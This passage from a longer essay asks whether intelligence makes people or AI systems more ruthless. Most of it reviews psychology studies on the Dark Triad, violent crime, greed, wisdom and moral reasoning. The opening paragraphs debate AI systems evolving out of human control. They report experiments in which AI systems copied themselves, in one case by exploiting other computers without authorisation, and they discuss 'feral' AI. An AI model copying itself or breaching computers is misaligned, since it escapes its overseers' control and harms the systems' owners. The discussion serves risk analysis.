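The two sides also disagree about who does the selecting. Müller and his co-authors say that when developers publish their models, thousands of users can copy and modify them, and some will want systems that evade filters or attack other computers. Boudry answers that these users are still breeders, even if their tastes differ, just as medieval farmers produced many kinds of dog without a central plan. He makes a similar point about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of programs that rewrite their own code. People set the coding tests that largely determine which versions produce new ones.

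Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even careful breeding can go wrong, because developers can test only how a complex system behaves and may miss rare disasters. For example, a system that fails catastrophically once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other computers without authorisation. They admit that evolution didn't cause this copying, but say that the copying could make the ecosystem scenario possible.

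Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, notes that breeders have nearly always judged animals by outward traits. He supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can copy themselves, but thinks a release is likely eventually. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with docile AI systems hunting feral ones. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, he says, and predators rarely eat all their prey. He acknowledges that humans helped wipe out many large animals, but argues that those animals were no match for us in intelligence, whereas feral machines would face other machines.

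The disagreement is now largely about how close people are to losing control of how AI systems reproduce, and how well they can select among systems while they still have that control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable thresholds so that regulators can tell when a system has become able to evolve. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models people who repair AI systems or give extra resources to those whose behaviour they like. If people don't choose accurately enough which systems to help, selection favours no behaviour that benefits humans, even when the systems can't repair themselves. This resembles the earlier example, in which corner-cutters spread unless inspectors caught at least one in six.

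### Dominance and prestige

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, has claimed that anything that wants to survive learns through evolution to lie and manipulate. Many people similarly believe that ambitious office workers have to be ruthless. Psychologists can test this by measuring people's personalities and seeing who gains influence.

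In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) distinguished two routes to influence, dominance and prestige. People who use dominance make others fear them through force or intimidation, while people who use prestige win respect by sharing skill or knowledge. For example, a foreman relies on dominance if his workers obey because he might sack them, and on prestige if they ask for his advice.

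The researchers put nearly 200 students into small groups of strangers. Each student privately ranked items by how useful they would be to a crew stranded on the moon, and each group then had to agree on a ranking. Afterwards the students rated one another. The researchers also compared each private ranking with the group's final one to see whose opinions had prevailed.

Dominant students and prestigious students both had more influence than others, according to the ratings and the rankings. The prestigious students were well liked, but the dominant ones weren't. In a second study, people who watched video clips of the groups spent more time looking at both kinds of student than at those who were neither.

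Intimidation can work, at least briefly, among people who have just met. But a pushy student in a laboratory study can't sack the other participants, and they don't have to work with him the next week. In a longer relationship, he might gain more if he had power over the others, or lose more because they would have time to unite against him.

### Following people at work

Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) report two preregistered studies in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*. They measured students' personalities before the students began their careers, then examined how much power they had in their organisations about 14 years later. Measuring personality first matters because power might itself make people disagreeable.

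In the studies, disagreeable people gained no more power than others. Extraverts did gain more, so the studies could detect an advantage from personality. The researchers also found no sign that disagreeable people did better in organisations with a more cutthroat culture.

Their second study, which also used ratings from co-workers, suggests why. Disagreeable people were more aggressive and intimidating, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less generous and helpful, which was associated with having less. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so aggression may bring some reward even though a disagreeable personality overall doesn't. Still, disagreeable people gained power about as often as anybody else, so these organisations weren't keeping them out.

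The evidence for the opposing view is stronger in studies of pay. *Do Nice Guys—and Gals—Really Finish Last?* (Judge, Livingston and Hurst, 2012) used three surveys covering nearly 10,000 workers and found that less agreeable people earned more. In one comparison, disagreeable men earned about 18% more than agreeable men, while the difference among women was about 5%. In a separate experiment, business students playing personnel managers were less willing to choose men described as highly agreeable.

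But low agreeableness is a poor measure of ruthlessness, because a bully may score low and so may an honest person who refuses a first salary offer. Pay also differs from power, so these results don't directly contradict those of Anderson and colleagues.

In *Do Bad Guys Get Ahead or Fall Behind?*, Spurk, Keller and Hirschi (2016) surveyed 793 German employees early in their careers about more clearly ruthless traits, the Dark Triad of narcissism (an inflated sense of self-importance), Machiavellianism (a calculating readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsiveness). Narcissists had higher salaries and Machiavellians were more likely to hold leadership positions, but people high in psychopathy did worse on both. Since the survey measured traits and success at the same time, success may have made some people more narcissistic. Still, the results suggest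 that workplaces reward some kinds of selfishness and punish others.

### Three separate questions

Ruthless people can get ahead without being clever, though people often take their success as a sign of intelligence. An employer might promote bullies who are no cleverer than their colleagues. To judge whether success is such a sign, we have to ask whether domination is rewarded, whether intelligent people are more likely to seek it, and whether intelligence makes those who seek it more successful. The studies of personality at work bear only on whether domination is rewarded.

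Invented figures for the chance of reaching a senior position show how the answers can differ.

| | Highly intelligent | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People who try to dominate | 30% | 15% |
| People who don't | 40% | 20% |

In this firm, people at either level of intelligence are more likely to succeed if they don't dominate others. But intelligence still doubles a dominator's chance of success. The table can't show whether intelligent employees are more likely to dominate others, because it doesn't give the number of people in each group.

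Intelligence seems to help people become leaders. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and Leadership*, combined 151 samples and estimated a correlation of 0.27 after statistical corrections, or 0.21 with fewer corrections. But the estimate covers leaders of every kind. To find out whether intelligence is especially useful for domination, researchers would have to compare how much it helps domineering people with how much it helps others. In the invented firm, intelligence helps bullies no more than anyone else, since it doubles everyone's chances.

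Rewards may still affect whether intelligent people seek to dominate. A clever employee may be the first to notice whether her firm promotes bullies or helpful people. How she responds will depend partly on whether she minds hurting her colleagues.

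## Are more intelligent people less cruel, less greedy or more generous?

Psychologists have tested whether intelligent people are more likely to be ruthless by comparing intelligence scores with measures of how callous, manipulative or violent people are. The evidence on psychopathy and crime covers tens or hundreds of thousands of people, but the evidence on sadism, greed and generosity is much weaker.

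### Two predictions about ruthless people

O'Boyle and colleagues tested two opposite hypotheses about how intelligence relates to the Dark Triad traits. According to the "evil genius" hypothesis, more intelligent people are more likely to be manipulative and callous, because intelligence helps them avoid the consequences of behaving badly. For example, a clever liar can remember what he told each of his friends, so he keeps his friends for longer. According to the "compensatory" hypothesis, less intelligent people are more likely to have these traits, because they manipulate others when they can't succeed in more respectable ways. For example, a salesman who doesn't understand his products well enough to explain them may lie about them instead.

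O'Boyle and colleagues combined 48 samples containing 10,313 people, nearly all from the United States and Canada. The average correlations of intelligence with psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism were between −0.05 and 0.03, and none differed reliably from zero. Among students, more Machiavellian people scored slightly higher on intelligence tests (a correlation of 0.08), but in the general population they scored slightly lower (−0.04).

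*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) combined 143 studies and found a similar result. Psychopathy correlated with intelligence at −0.075 among 34,253 people. The correlations for Machiavellianism and narcissism were both about 0.02, not reliably different from zero. However, these were based on only 1,901 and 2,634 people, respectively. When Michels separated general, verbal and non-verbal tests, the average correlations for the three traits ranged from about −0.06 to 0.08.

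Even the largest of these average correlations accounts for less than 1% of the variation (0.08 squared is 0.0064). The overall correlation for psychopathy is just as weak. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 48 of every 100 people in the more psychopathic half of the population are in the more intelligent half, compared with 50 if the traits were unrelated.

An average near zero could hide two effects that cancel out. Some clever people might manipulate others because they are good at it, and some less clever people because they have no better option. O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that moderate manipulation and callousness might go with above-average intelligence, and very high or very low levels with low intelligence. Michels looked for a curve in the individual scores of 966 people from seven earlier studies and found that a straight line described the relation between psychopathy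 and IQ almost as well. Michels had too little data to run the same check on Machiavellianism, the trait that seems to require the most planning.

Most of the seven data sets gave correlations of around −0.1 when Michels analysed them separately, but the combined sample of 966 people gave −0.32. The separate correlations may be weaker because a relation is hard to see when everyone in a sample is similar. Height, for example, would seem to matter little in basketball if we studied only professional players. But combining samples can also create a correlation. Suppose the inmates of one prison are more psychopathic than the patients of a certain clinic, and have also had less schooling. Combining the two groups could then link psychopathy to low test scores, even if there was no such link within either group. Michels thinks the average from more than 100 studies is probably more credible than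 the result from these seven data sets, which is reasonable.

### Could clever people be hiding their ruthlessness?

Many of these studies use questionnaires that ask people to describe themselves. A supporter of the evil genius hypothesis can object that a clever manipulator knows which answers would make him look bad, and avoids them. O'Boyle and colleagues accept that people can distort their answers about Machiavellianism and psychopathy this way. If intelligent people do so more skilfully, the measured correlation will be too low, and a real positive link could look like zero. But people have little reason to lie in an anonymous survey, and if intelligent people know their own faults better and admit them more readily, the correlation will be too high.

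Most of the psychopathy studies Michels combined used the Psychopathy Checklist, which is less vulnerable to dishonest answers than a questionnaire because an assessor fills it in after interviewing the person and looking at their records. The average link between psychopathy and intelligence was still slightly negative, so dishonest answers to questionnaires are unlikely to be hiding a strong positive one.

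But the checklist counts criminal behaviour, so a clever psychopath who has never been caught may score lower than a less clever one who has. O'Boyle and colleagues recommend also asking people who know the person well, which would help unless the person has deceived them too.

### Psychopaths in prison

O'Boyle and colleagues left out prisoners and psychiatric patients because other psychologists had defined the Dark Triad for the general population. Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell (2018), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems*, objected that this could bias the results, since Robert Hare designed the Psychopathy Checklist for prisoners. Their own analysis included prisoners, and the published version, *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (2019), gives a correlation of −0.07 between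 psychopathy and intelligence, so including prisoners made little difference to the average.

Prison samples can still be misleading, because people aren't sent to prison at random. Suppose 10% of people at every level of intelligence are psychopathic. Among those who are not psychopathic, 4% of the less intelligent half and 1% of the more intelligent half go to prison. Psychopathy raises the risk by 9 percentage points in both halves. The table shows what happens to 1,000 people from each half.

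| | Less intelligent half | More intelligent half |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic people in prison | 13 | 10 |
| Other people in prison | 36 | 9 |
| Share of prisoners who are psychopathic | 27% | 53% |

A psychologist who worked only in this prison would find that the more intelligent inmates were much more likely than the others to be psychopaths, although intelligence and psychopathy are unrelated in the population. Intelligent people rarely end up there unless something else, such as psychopathy, gets them into trouble. Comparing psychopathic prisoners with ordinary people outside would create the opposite bias, making psychopaths look less intelligent than they are, because 13 of the 23 psychopathic prisoners come from the less intelligent half of the population.

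### Knowing what is right without caring

Psychologists often divide psychopathy into an interpersonal part (charm, grandiosity and manipulation), an affective part (lack of empathy and remorse), an impulsive lifestyle, and antisocial behaviour. *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* found that more intelligent people scored slightly higher on the interpersonal part (about 0.14) and slightly lower on the affective part (about −0.16).

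The link between intelligence and charm and manipulation is doubtful. It was barely statistically significant, it didn't appear reliably on verbal or non-verbal tests taken separately, and Michels found no link. There is more agreement that impulsive and antisocial behaviour goes with slightly lower intelligence. Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues put that correlation at −0.09.

Even if callous people are a little less intelligent on average, many highly intelligent people are callous. If the correlation is −0.16 and scores on both traits follow a bell curve, almost 6,000 people in a city of a million would be in both the most intelligent tenth and the most callous tenth, compared with 10,000 if the traits were unrelated.

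Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) support a common view of psychopaths in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy volunteers, and the psychopaths' judgements followed the same pattern as the other groups'. This suggests that people can have ordinary moral knowledge and very little moral motivation. But the study was small, and someone can give the usual answer to a dilemma without understanding why it matters to people, as Dung's amoralist professor might.

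*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* combined 42 studies of 7,463 people and found that those with more psychopathic traits were worse at working out what others think or feel. The link was stronger for interpersonal and affective traits than for an impulsive, antisocial way of life. This fits Aristotle's view that bad character distorts what a person sees. But the cause could be lack of interest, because people who don't care how others feel have little reason to practise working it out.

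*Executive functions in psychopathy*, a meta-analysis, found that psychopathic people are slightly worse at planning and at holding back impulses, but only because of their impulsive and antisocial traits. People high in the interpersonal and affective traits, which include callousness, showed no such deficit and sometimes did better than others. So, as Hume and Bostrom would expect, callousness doesn't appear to damage instrumental rationality.

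### Sadism

Psychologists study cruelty in the strict sense, the enjoyment of other people's suffering, with questionnaires about everyday sadism. None of the Dark Triad traits is the same as cruelty in this sense. A narcissist may hurt people to win admiration, and a Machiavellian may do so to get a promotion.

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) tested whether such questionnaires predict behaviour. In one experiment, people with high sadism scores were more likely to volunteer to kill insects. In another, participants had a chance to hurt an innocent person. When this was easy, people with high scores for sadism or the Dark Triad traits tended to do it. But only those with high sadism scores were willing to do extra work for the chance, which is good evidence that they wanted the victim to suffer.

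More sadistic people tended to have lower IQs in an online sample of 701 people, with a correlation of −0.24 (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024, *Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?*). This is stronger than any of the average correlations for the Dark Triad, but it accounts for less than 6% of the variation. With a correlation of this size, about 42 of every 100 people in the more sadistic half would be in the more intelligent half.

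The same sample gave a correlation of −0.20 for narcissism, where the meta-analyses found almost none, and Erceg and colleagues say they are unsure why. One possibility is that some participants didn't read the questions. Most people score near the bottom of a sadism scale, so someone who clicks at random will look unusually sadistic and do very badly on an intelligence test. Suppose sadism and intelligence are unrelated but 5% of participants click at random. If they score two standard deviations above everyone else on sadism and two below on the test, the correlation will be about −0.16. I don't think we can put much weight on the figure of −0.24 until other researchers find something similar.

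Research on emotional intelligence, which covers skills such as recognising and managing feelings, gives mixed results. *Effect of the Dark Tetrad on Emotional Intelligence* (Sokić, 2022) found that sadism went with lower emotional intelligence among 322 Croatian adults. But PsyPost's *Study finds heightened emotional intelligence among incarcerated offenders with sexual sadism* reports that imprisoned sexual offenders with sadistic traits tended to be better than the other offenders at managing their own and other people's emotions. This may be because prison selected these men in the way described above, or because offenders who want to control a victim become good at managing fear. We can't infer from either result how sadists would do on an ordinary intelligence test.

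### Violent crime

In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) studied 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. The men had taken an intelligence test at about 18, when military service was compulsory, and the researchers compared their scores with court records up to 2009. They counted crimes such as assault, robbery, threats and homicide, but not sexual offences.

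Men were less likely to have a conviction with each step up the nine-point intelligence scale. Among men with a full brother in the study, those with a violent conviction averaged 3.9 and the others averaged 5.2 (*d* = 0.72). This difference is much larger than we would expect from the weak correlations for psychopathy.

Frisell and colleagues report a coefficient of −0.19 for each point on the scale (this is not a correlation). It means that if a man of average intelligence has a 6% risk of a violent conviction, a man two points lower has a risk of about 12%. The coefficient barely changed, to −0.18, when they allowed for family income, town size and whether the mother was single.

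Those measures leave out much of what happens in a family, so the researchers also compared brothers. The less intelligent brother was more likely to have a conviction, so the home that two brothers share can't explain the whole link. But the coefficient fell to −0.10, which would give the man two points below average in the example a risk of about 9% instead of 12%. The coefficient was −0.13 for half-brothers who grew up together and −0.16 for those who grew up apart.

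A bad neighbourhood or a violent father that affected both brothers equally therefore can't explain the whole link, though such things probably explain some of it. Errors in the test would also shrink the coefficient among brothers, because brothers tend to have similar scores, so errors make up more of the difference between them. But Frisell and colleagues calculate that, with a reasonably accurate test, errors alone would have shrunk it only to between −0.14 and −0.17.

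*No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders* used the same kind of comparison with more than 650,000 people in Finland and found no sign that low family income in childhood caused later arrests for violent crime. Frisell and colleagues speculate that parenting may be more important than income, since some parents find it harder to provide a stable home for an aggressive child.

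Comparing brothers doesn't prove that low intelligence causes violence. Brothers share only about half of the genes that vary between people, and they have different friends and accidents. If one brother is more impulsive, he may do worse on the test and also get into more fights. The order of events is uncertain too, because a boy who is always in trouble may miss school and so score lower at 18.

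Court records also count only people who were caught. Suppose that 10% of both more and less intelligent men commit a violent crime, but the courts convict 60% of the less intelligent offenders and 30% of the others. Court records would then list 6% of the less intelligent men and 3% of the more intelligent men as violent offenders. A difference in conviction rates like this makes the link between low intelligence and violence look stronger than it is. Frisell and colleagues think this probably explains part of the link they found, since less intelligent offenders may be easier to identify and worse at deceiving the police.

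We can't infer much about cruelty from these convictions for violent crime, because a man may rob a shop for money or hit someone in a panic. They also don't cover the kinds of harm that intelligent people are better placed to do. A factory manager who hides the results of a safety test may injure more people than any robber, but he won't appear in a register of violent crime.

### Greed

Studies that compare greed directly with intelligence scores are hard to find. The closest evidence concerns a broader trait called Honesty-Humility, which combines fairness, modesty and sincerity with a lack of greed. Michels cites research that found this trait to be unrelated to cognitive ability. We might expect a strong link between greed and intelligence to show up in that research, but a weak one could easily disappear when psychologists average greed with the other three traits.

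Researchers know more about greed and income. Hoyer, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2022), in *Greed*, surveyed a representative sample of 2,367 Dutch people. Greed had no link with personal income (−0.01) and a very weak one with household income (0.07). Greedier people were less satisfied with their lives (−0.14).

Earlier results on greed and income conflict. *Greed and adolescent financial behavior* found that the greedier of 3,899 adolescents had more income, but also spent more, saved less often and were more often in debt. Hoyer and colleagues describe another study in which greedy people over 35 earned less than others, although greedy sales managers earned more. These results don't show how intelligent greedy people are, because income depends on hours, luck and choice of job as well as ability, and a greedy person may take a well-paid job that a cleverer person turns down.

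Greedy people often handle money badly, but that alone doesn't show that they are less intelligent. *Dispositional greed*, which tested a greed questionnaire on samples totalling 6,092 people, found that greedier people tended to be more impulsive and have poorer self-control. *Hungry Ghosts Eat Casino Chips* (Weller, Zeelenberg and Summers, 2025) found that greedier people in Dutch and English samples gambled more and suffered more harm from it. In the English sample, they also had more distorted beliefs about gambling.

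But we can infer almost nothing about a third correlation from two weak ones. Suppose greed correlates at 0.24 with impulsiveness, and impulsiveness at −0.2 with intelligence. If impulsiveness were the only connection between greed and intelligence, they would correlate at 0.24 × −0.2, or about −0.05. Any other connection could cancel or reverse this. For example, ambitious students might be both greedier and better prepared for tests.

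### Generosity

PsyPost's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self directedness and benevolence study finds* describes research in which people with higher intelligence scores attached slightly more importance to benevolence, meaning concern for the welfare of the people around them. This doesn't show that they acted more generously. The link appeared for crystallized intelligence, which is knowledge built up over time, such as vocabulary, but not for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. People may therefore have learned to value benevolence, or learned that they ought to say they do, while learning other things.

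Experiments with real money have given inconsistent results, even within a single study when ability and generosity were measured in different ways. In a dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who has no say. *Too smart to be selfish?* (Chen, Chiu, Smith and Yamada, 2013) compared students' gifts with their SAT scores and university grades. Students with higher SAT mathematics scores gave more. Students with better grades gave less in the dictator game but were more generous in a series of similar decisions involving smaller amounts.

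The higher-scoring students studied by Proto and colleagues cooperated more, but they also earned more by doing so, so their cooperation may have been self-interested. Dictator games at least avoid this problem, because a selfish person gains nothing by giving unless he wants to impress the experimenter.

Outside the laboratory, income distorts the comparison. Intelligent people earn more on average, and giving $100 is a smaller sacrifice for someone with more money. Suppose everyone gives 1% of their income to charity. If people with above-average intelligence scores earn $60,000 and the others earn $40,000, the first group will give $600 each and the second $400. Intelligence will correlate with the size of the gifts, although nobody is more willing to give than anyone else. Higher pay could also make intelligent people look more honest, since a person with a good salary has less reason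 to steal.

But a comfortable life doesn't necessarily make people less greedy. Hoyer, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2021) describe a large Chinese study in which adolescents who had grown up in wealthier families were greedier. The link appeared only among those without siblings. If wealth makes some people greedier and intelligent people tend to be wealthier, wealth could also make intelligent people greedier than they would otherwise be.

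Whether researchers should adjust for income, by comparing people who earn the same amount, depends on what they want to know. If intelligent people give more only because they earn more, the adjustment correctly shows that they care no more about others than less intelligent people with the same income. But it also leaves out the extra money charities receive because intelligence raised the donors' incomes.

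## Do intelligence and moral reasoning make people wiser and better behaved?

Generous or law-abiding people can still handle a family quarrel badly or give terrible advice, so psychologists have tried to measure wisdom itself. *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) reports that a task force of researchers agreed to define wisdom as morally grounded reasoning and problem-solving in situations that can affect other people. By this definition, a wise person needs moral knowledge and the motivation to balance her own interests against other people's, but wisdom tests mostly examine how people reason.

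### How psychologists score wisdom

In a test developed in Berlin, an interviewer says that a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away, and asks what one could consider and do. Participants think aloud, and trained coders rate their answers for knowledge of life, practical strategies, attention to context, tolerance of other values and handling of uncertainty. A participant would score low for simply saying that fifteen is too young, and higher for first asking whether the girl is ill or lives where such marriages are normal.

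The psychologist Igor Grossmann measures what he calls wise reasoning by giving participants stories about conflicts between people or groups and asking how each conflict will develop. Coders look for signs of wise reasoning in the answers, which include admitting the limits of one's knowledge, taking other people's viewpoints, expecting change, and looking for a compromise. If the story were about two sisters fighting over their mother's house, the answer "the older one will win, she always does" would score low.

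Other tests ask people to rate themselves, but a foolish person may not notice his own faults and so may give himself a high score. The measures also agree poorly, with correlations usually between 0.2 and 0.4. None of them records what people go on to do. A crooked lawyer who wanted to cheat both sisters could understand each one's point of view and propose a sensible-sounding compromise.

### Are intelligent people wiser?

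Dong and colleagues combined 17 samples that measured both wisdom and intelligence. The correlation was positive but small on average, and it varied by test.

| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| All wisdom measures and intelligence | 0.12 |
| Self-rated wisdom and intelligence | 0.03 (not reliably different from zero) |
| Grossmann's stories and intelligence | 0.05 (not reliably different from zero) |
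| Berlin test and intelligence | 0.22 |
| All wisdom measures and crystallized intelligence | 0.21 |
| All wisdom measures and fluid intelligence | 0.07 |

Published and unpublished studies gave the same average, so researchers don't seem to have hidden disappointing results. The Berlin test shows the strongest link with intelligence, probably because it gives credit for knowledge and because people with large vocabularies can say more in a long spoken answer. The link almost disappears with Grossmann's scoring, which gives less credit for knowledge.

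Even the link with the Berlin test may have little to do with caring about others. *How to measure wisdom* compared several tests and found that Berlin scores were unrelated to empathy (−0.01), although people who rated themselves as wise also scored higher on empathy. Dong and colleagues similarly found that people whose answers were judged wise by others were no more agreeable than anyone else. People who rated themselves as wise were more agreeable, but both measures rely on people's descriptions of themselves.

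Experience seems to help a little. Grossmann, Na and colleagues (2010), in *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age*, found that older Americans reasoned more wisely about social conflicts, even though many kinds of thinking decline with age. But when Dong and colleagues combined studies, age correlated at only 0.11 with scores on Grossmann's stories, and at 0.04 with wisdom measures overall. Aristotle was probably right that wisdom takes years to learn, but many people don't learn it as they age.

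Education and money don't reliably make people wiser either. Brienza and Grossmann (2017), in *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, asked 2,145 Americans to recall a recent conflict with a friend or at work and say how they had thought about it. People with more education and income reported less wise reasoning, as did people with higher status than the person they were in conflict with. In a second study of 299 adults, which included ratings by observers, middle-class people again showed less wise reasoning, even after allowing for fluid and crystallized ability. Brienza and Grossmann suggest that people with few resources depend more on those around them and so have more to lose by mishandling a quarrel. The pattern held for personal conflicts but not for conflicts in society at large.

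### Other people's problems

Solomon Wachtler, a chief judge in New York, wrote important opinions on protecting people from abuse by their spouses. He later pleaded guilty to harassing his former mistress and threatening to kidnap her daughter. *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) uses him and King Solomon as examples of people who judged other people's affairs better than their own.

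Three experiments with 693 participants tested whether this is common. In the first, 104 students in relationships imagined that either their own partner or their best friend's partner had been unfaithful. They then said how important it was to seek a compromise and learn more about the circumstances, and how far they had considered other people's perspectives and how things might turn out. Those thinking about a friend scored about one standard deviation higher.

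Grossmann and Kross think that people get caught up in their own point of view when the problem is theirs. In a second experiment, they told some students to think about their own situation using their own name and "he" or "she" instead of "I". These students did about as well as those who thought about a friend's situation. A third experiment found the same pattern in both people aged 20–40 and people aged 60–80.

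The scoring may exaggerate the difference. A student knows more about her own relationship than about her friend's, so she has less reason to ask for more information. If her partner has slept with her close friend, leaving him without seeking a compromise may be wise. The effect may also depend on culture, because *Awe and Wise Reasoning* notes that people in some societies separate their own concerns less sharply from those of people close to them.

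Even so, the second experiment is hard to explain if wisdom is only a matter of ability, because the students didn't become more intelligent when they stopped saying "I". *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox* describes a further study in which people who cared a lot about being virtuous endorsed wise reasoning as much for their own problems as for other people's. What people want may therefore affect how well they use their understanding.

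### Tests of moral judgement

Psychologists have studied moral reasoning for longer than wisdom, usually by asking people about dilemmas. In the best-known one, a man can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he can't afford. Lawrence Kohlberg scored people on the reasons they gave, rather than on their answer. He placed fear of punishment at the bottom, respect for law and convention in the middle, and general principles of justice at the top. James Rest turned Kohlberg's approach into a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test, in which people rank the considerations that seem most important to them.

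Rest reported that scores on his Defining Issues Test usually correlate with measures of ability and achievement at between 0.2 and 0.5. These correlations are stronger than most of those between ability and wisdom, but they may partly reflect reading skill, because the statements expressing high principles are also the hardest to read. Emler, Renwick and Malone found in 1983 that conservative and moderate students could raise their scores by answering as a political radical would. The students evidently understood the "higher" reasons but preferred others, so the test partly measures political opinion.

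Moral judgement is modestly linked to behaviour. Rest and his colleagues estimated that it accounts for roughly 10–15% of the variation in conduct, a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4. Stams and colleagues (2006) combined 50 studies and found that young offenders showed less mature moral judgement than others their age (*d* = 0.76), a difference that remained after allowing for intelligence and social background. Poor moral reasoning may lead some teenagers into crime, but offending may also affect how they reason, since a boy who steals regularly has a reason to adopt the view that only getting caught matters.

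These figures also imply a limit to how much intelligence could improve conduct by improving moral reasoning. If intelligence correlates at 0.35 with moral judgement, and moral judgement at 0.35 with behaviour, the effect through moral judgement alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.12 between intelligence and behaviour.

### Ethics professors

If skill in moral reasoning makes people behave better, professors of ethics should behave better than their colleagues. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) tested this in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*. They surveyed American ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other departments about behavior such as voting, giving to charity, eating meat and keeping in touch with their mothers. They also checked some behavior directly, for example by sending emails that seemed to come from students and seeing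 who replied.

The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both of the other groups on any issue, though they held stricter views on some. About 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of the remaining professors. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, which was not reliably different from the rates in the other groups.

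Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and got much the same result, except that the German-speaking ethicists did report eating less meat. The finding holds up reasonably well, but it covers mostly small, everyday duties. Because it compares highly educated professors only with each other, it tests whether specialising in ethics improves conduct and can't show whether intelligence does. Some people may also choose to study ethics because they find it hard to behave well, and might have behaved worse without it.

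Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as the people around them. An ethicist who concludes that eating meat is wrong may therefore keep eating it, because her colleagues do and she still aims only to be about as good as they are.

Moral argument can sometimes change what people do. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or charity, then examined campus restaurant receipts for some of them. The share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat, and stayed at 52% in the other group. The students read an article, had the chance to watch a video and discussed the subject in class, so it isn't clear whether the reasoning or the pictures persuaded them.

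### Reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants

Benjamin Franklin describes in his autobiography how he stopped being a vegetarian. He considered killing fish a kind of murder, but on a sea voyage the frying cod smelled very good. He remembered seeing smaller fish taken out of the stomachs of bigger ones, decided that if fish ate each other he could eat them, and had a hearty dinner. He remarked that it is convenient to be a reasonable creature, since one can find a reason for anything one wants to do.

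Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. If Franklin was right, intelligence might make it worse, because a clever person can find better excuses. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They showed 1,111 American adults a table of results and asked what it implied. In one version, the table described a skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
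|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who didn't | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to do harm, since 75% of the patients who used it improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't. Many people notice that 223 patients improved with the cream and conclude that it works. As expected, people who were better with numbers more often reached the right conclusion.

Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of banning concealed handguns on crime in various cities. This time, people's politics affected whether they found the correct answer. People who were good with numbers were 45 percentage points more likely to find it if it favoured their political side than if it went against it. Among people who were bad with numbers, the gap was only 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively, doing the arithmetic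 only when they disliked the tempting wrong answer.

The result became famous but has not replicated well. Ballarini and Sloman (2017) used a similar design and did not find that numerate people were more biased. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans. The original pattern also need not reflect bias, because someone with good grounds for a belief is right to check surprising evidence more carefully than evidence that fits the belief.

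The failed replications suggest that intelligence neither removes this bias nor reliably makes it worse. A clever person's excuses may still do more harm, because other people are more likely to believe them.

### Does reasoning widen people's concern?

Even if reasoning does little to improve one person's conduct, it might change a society over centuries. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer starts from the evolved tendency to care about relatives, friends and members of one's own group. Members of a group have to defend their conduct to one another. A man who takes more than his share of meat can't just say that it benefits him, because that gives the others no reason to accept it. He has to offer a reason that would apply to anyone in his position.

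Singer thinks that people who begin to reason about ethics can't easily choose where to stop. Once they accept that their own interests don't count for more just because they are their own, they can ask why their tribe's interests should. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, which may take people further than they meant to go. Counting, for example, began for practical purposes and led to mathematics that nobody had planned.

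Singer's argument requires only that people already care about justifying themselves, not that moral truths motivate every mind. But people may care about justifying themselves only to their own group. Every member of the group can accept "He is one of us" as a reason, and outsiders aren't there to object. Educated slave owners in the American South read widely and wrote long defences of slavery, so they were plainly reasoning about it, but they stopped where it suited them. Singer can answer that they felt the need to write these defences, and that opponents could then attack the arguments in public. That seems right, but the South accepted the case against slavery only after military defeat.

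Steven Pinker extends Singer's idea in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, especially on tests of abstract reasoning. Pinker suggests that people who are used to abstract thinking find it easier to step outside their own point of view, and that this contributed to the decline of violence. The link between low test scores and violent convictions in Sweden is consistent with his suggestion.

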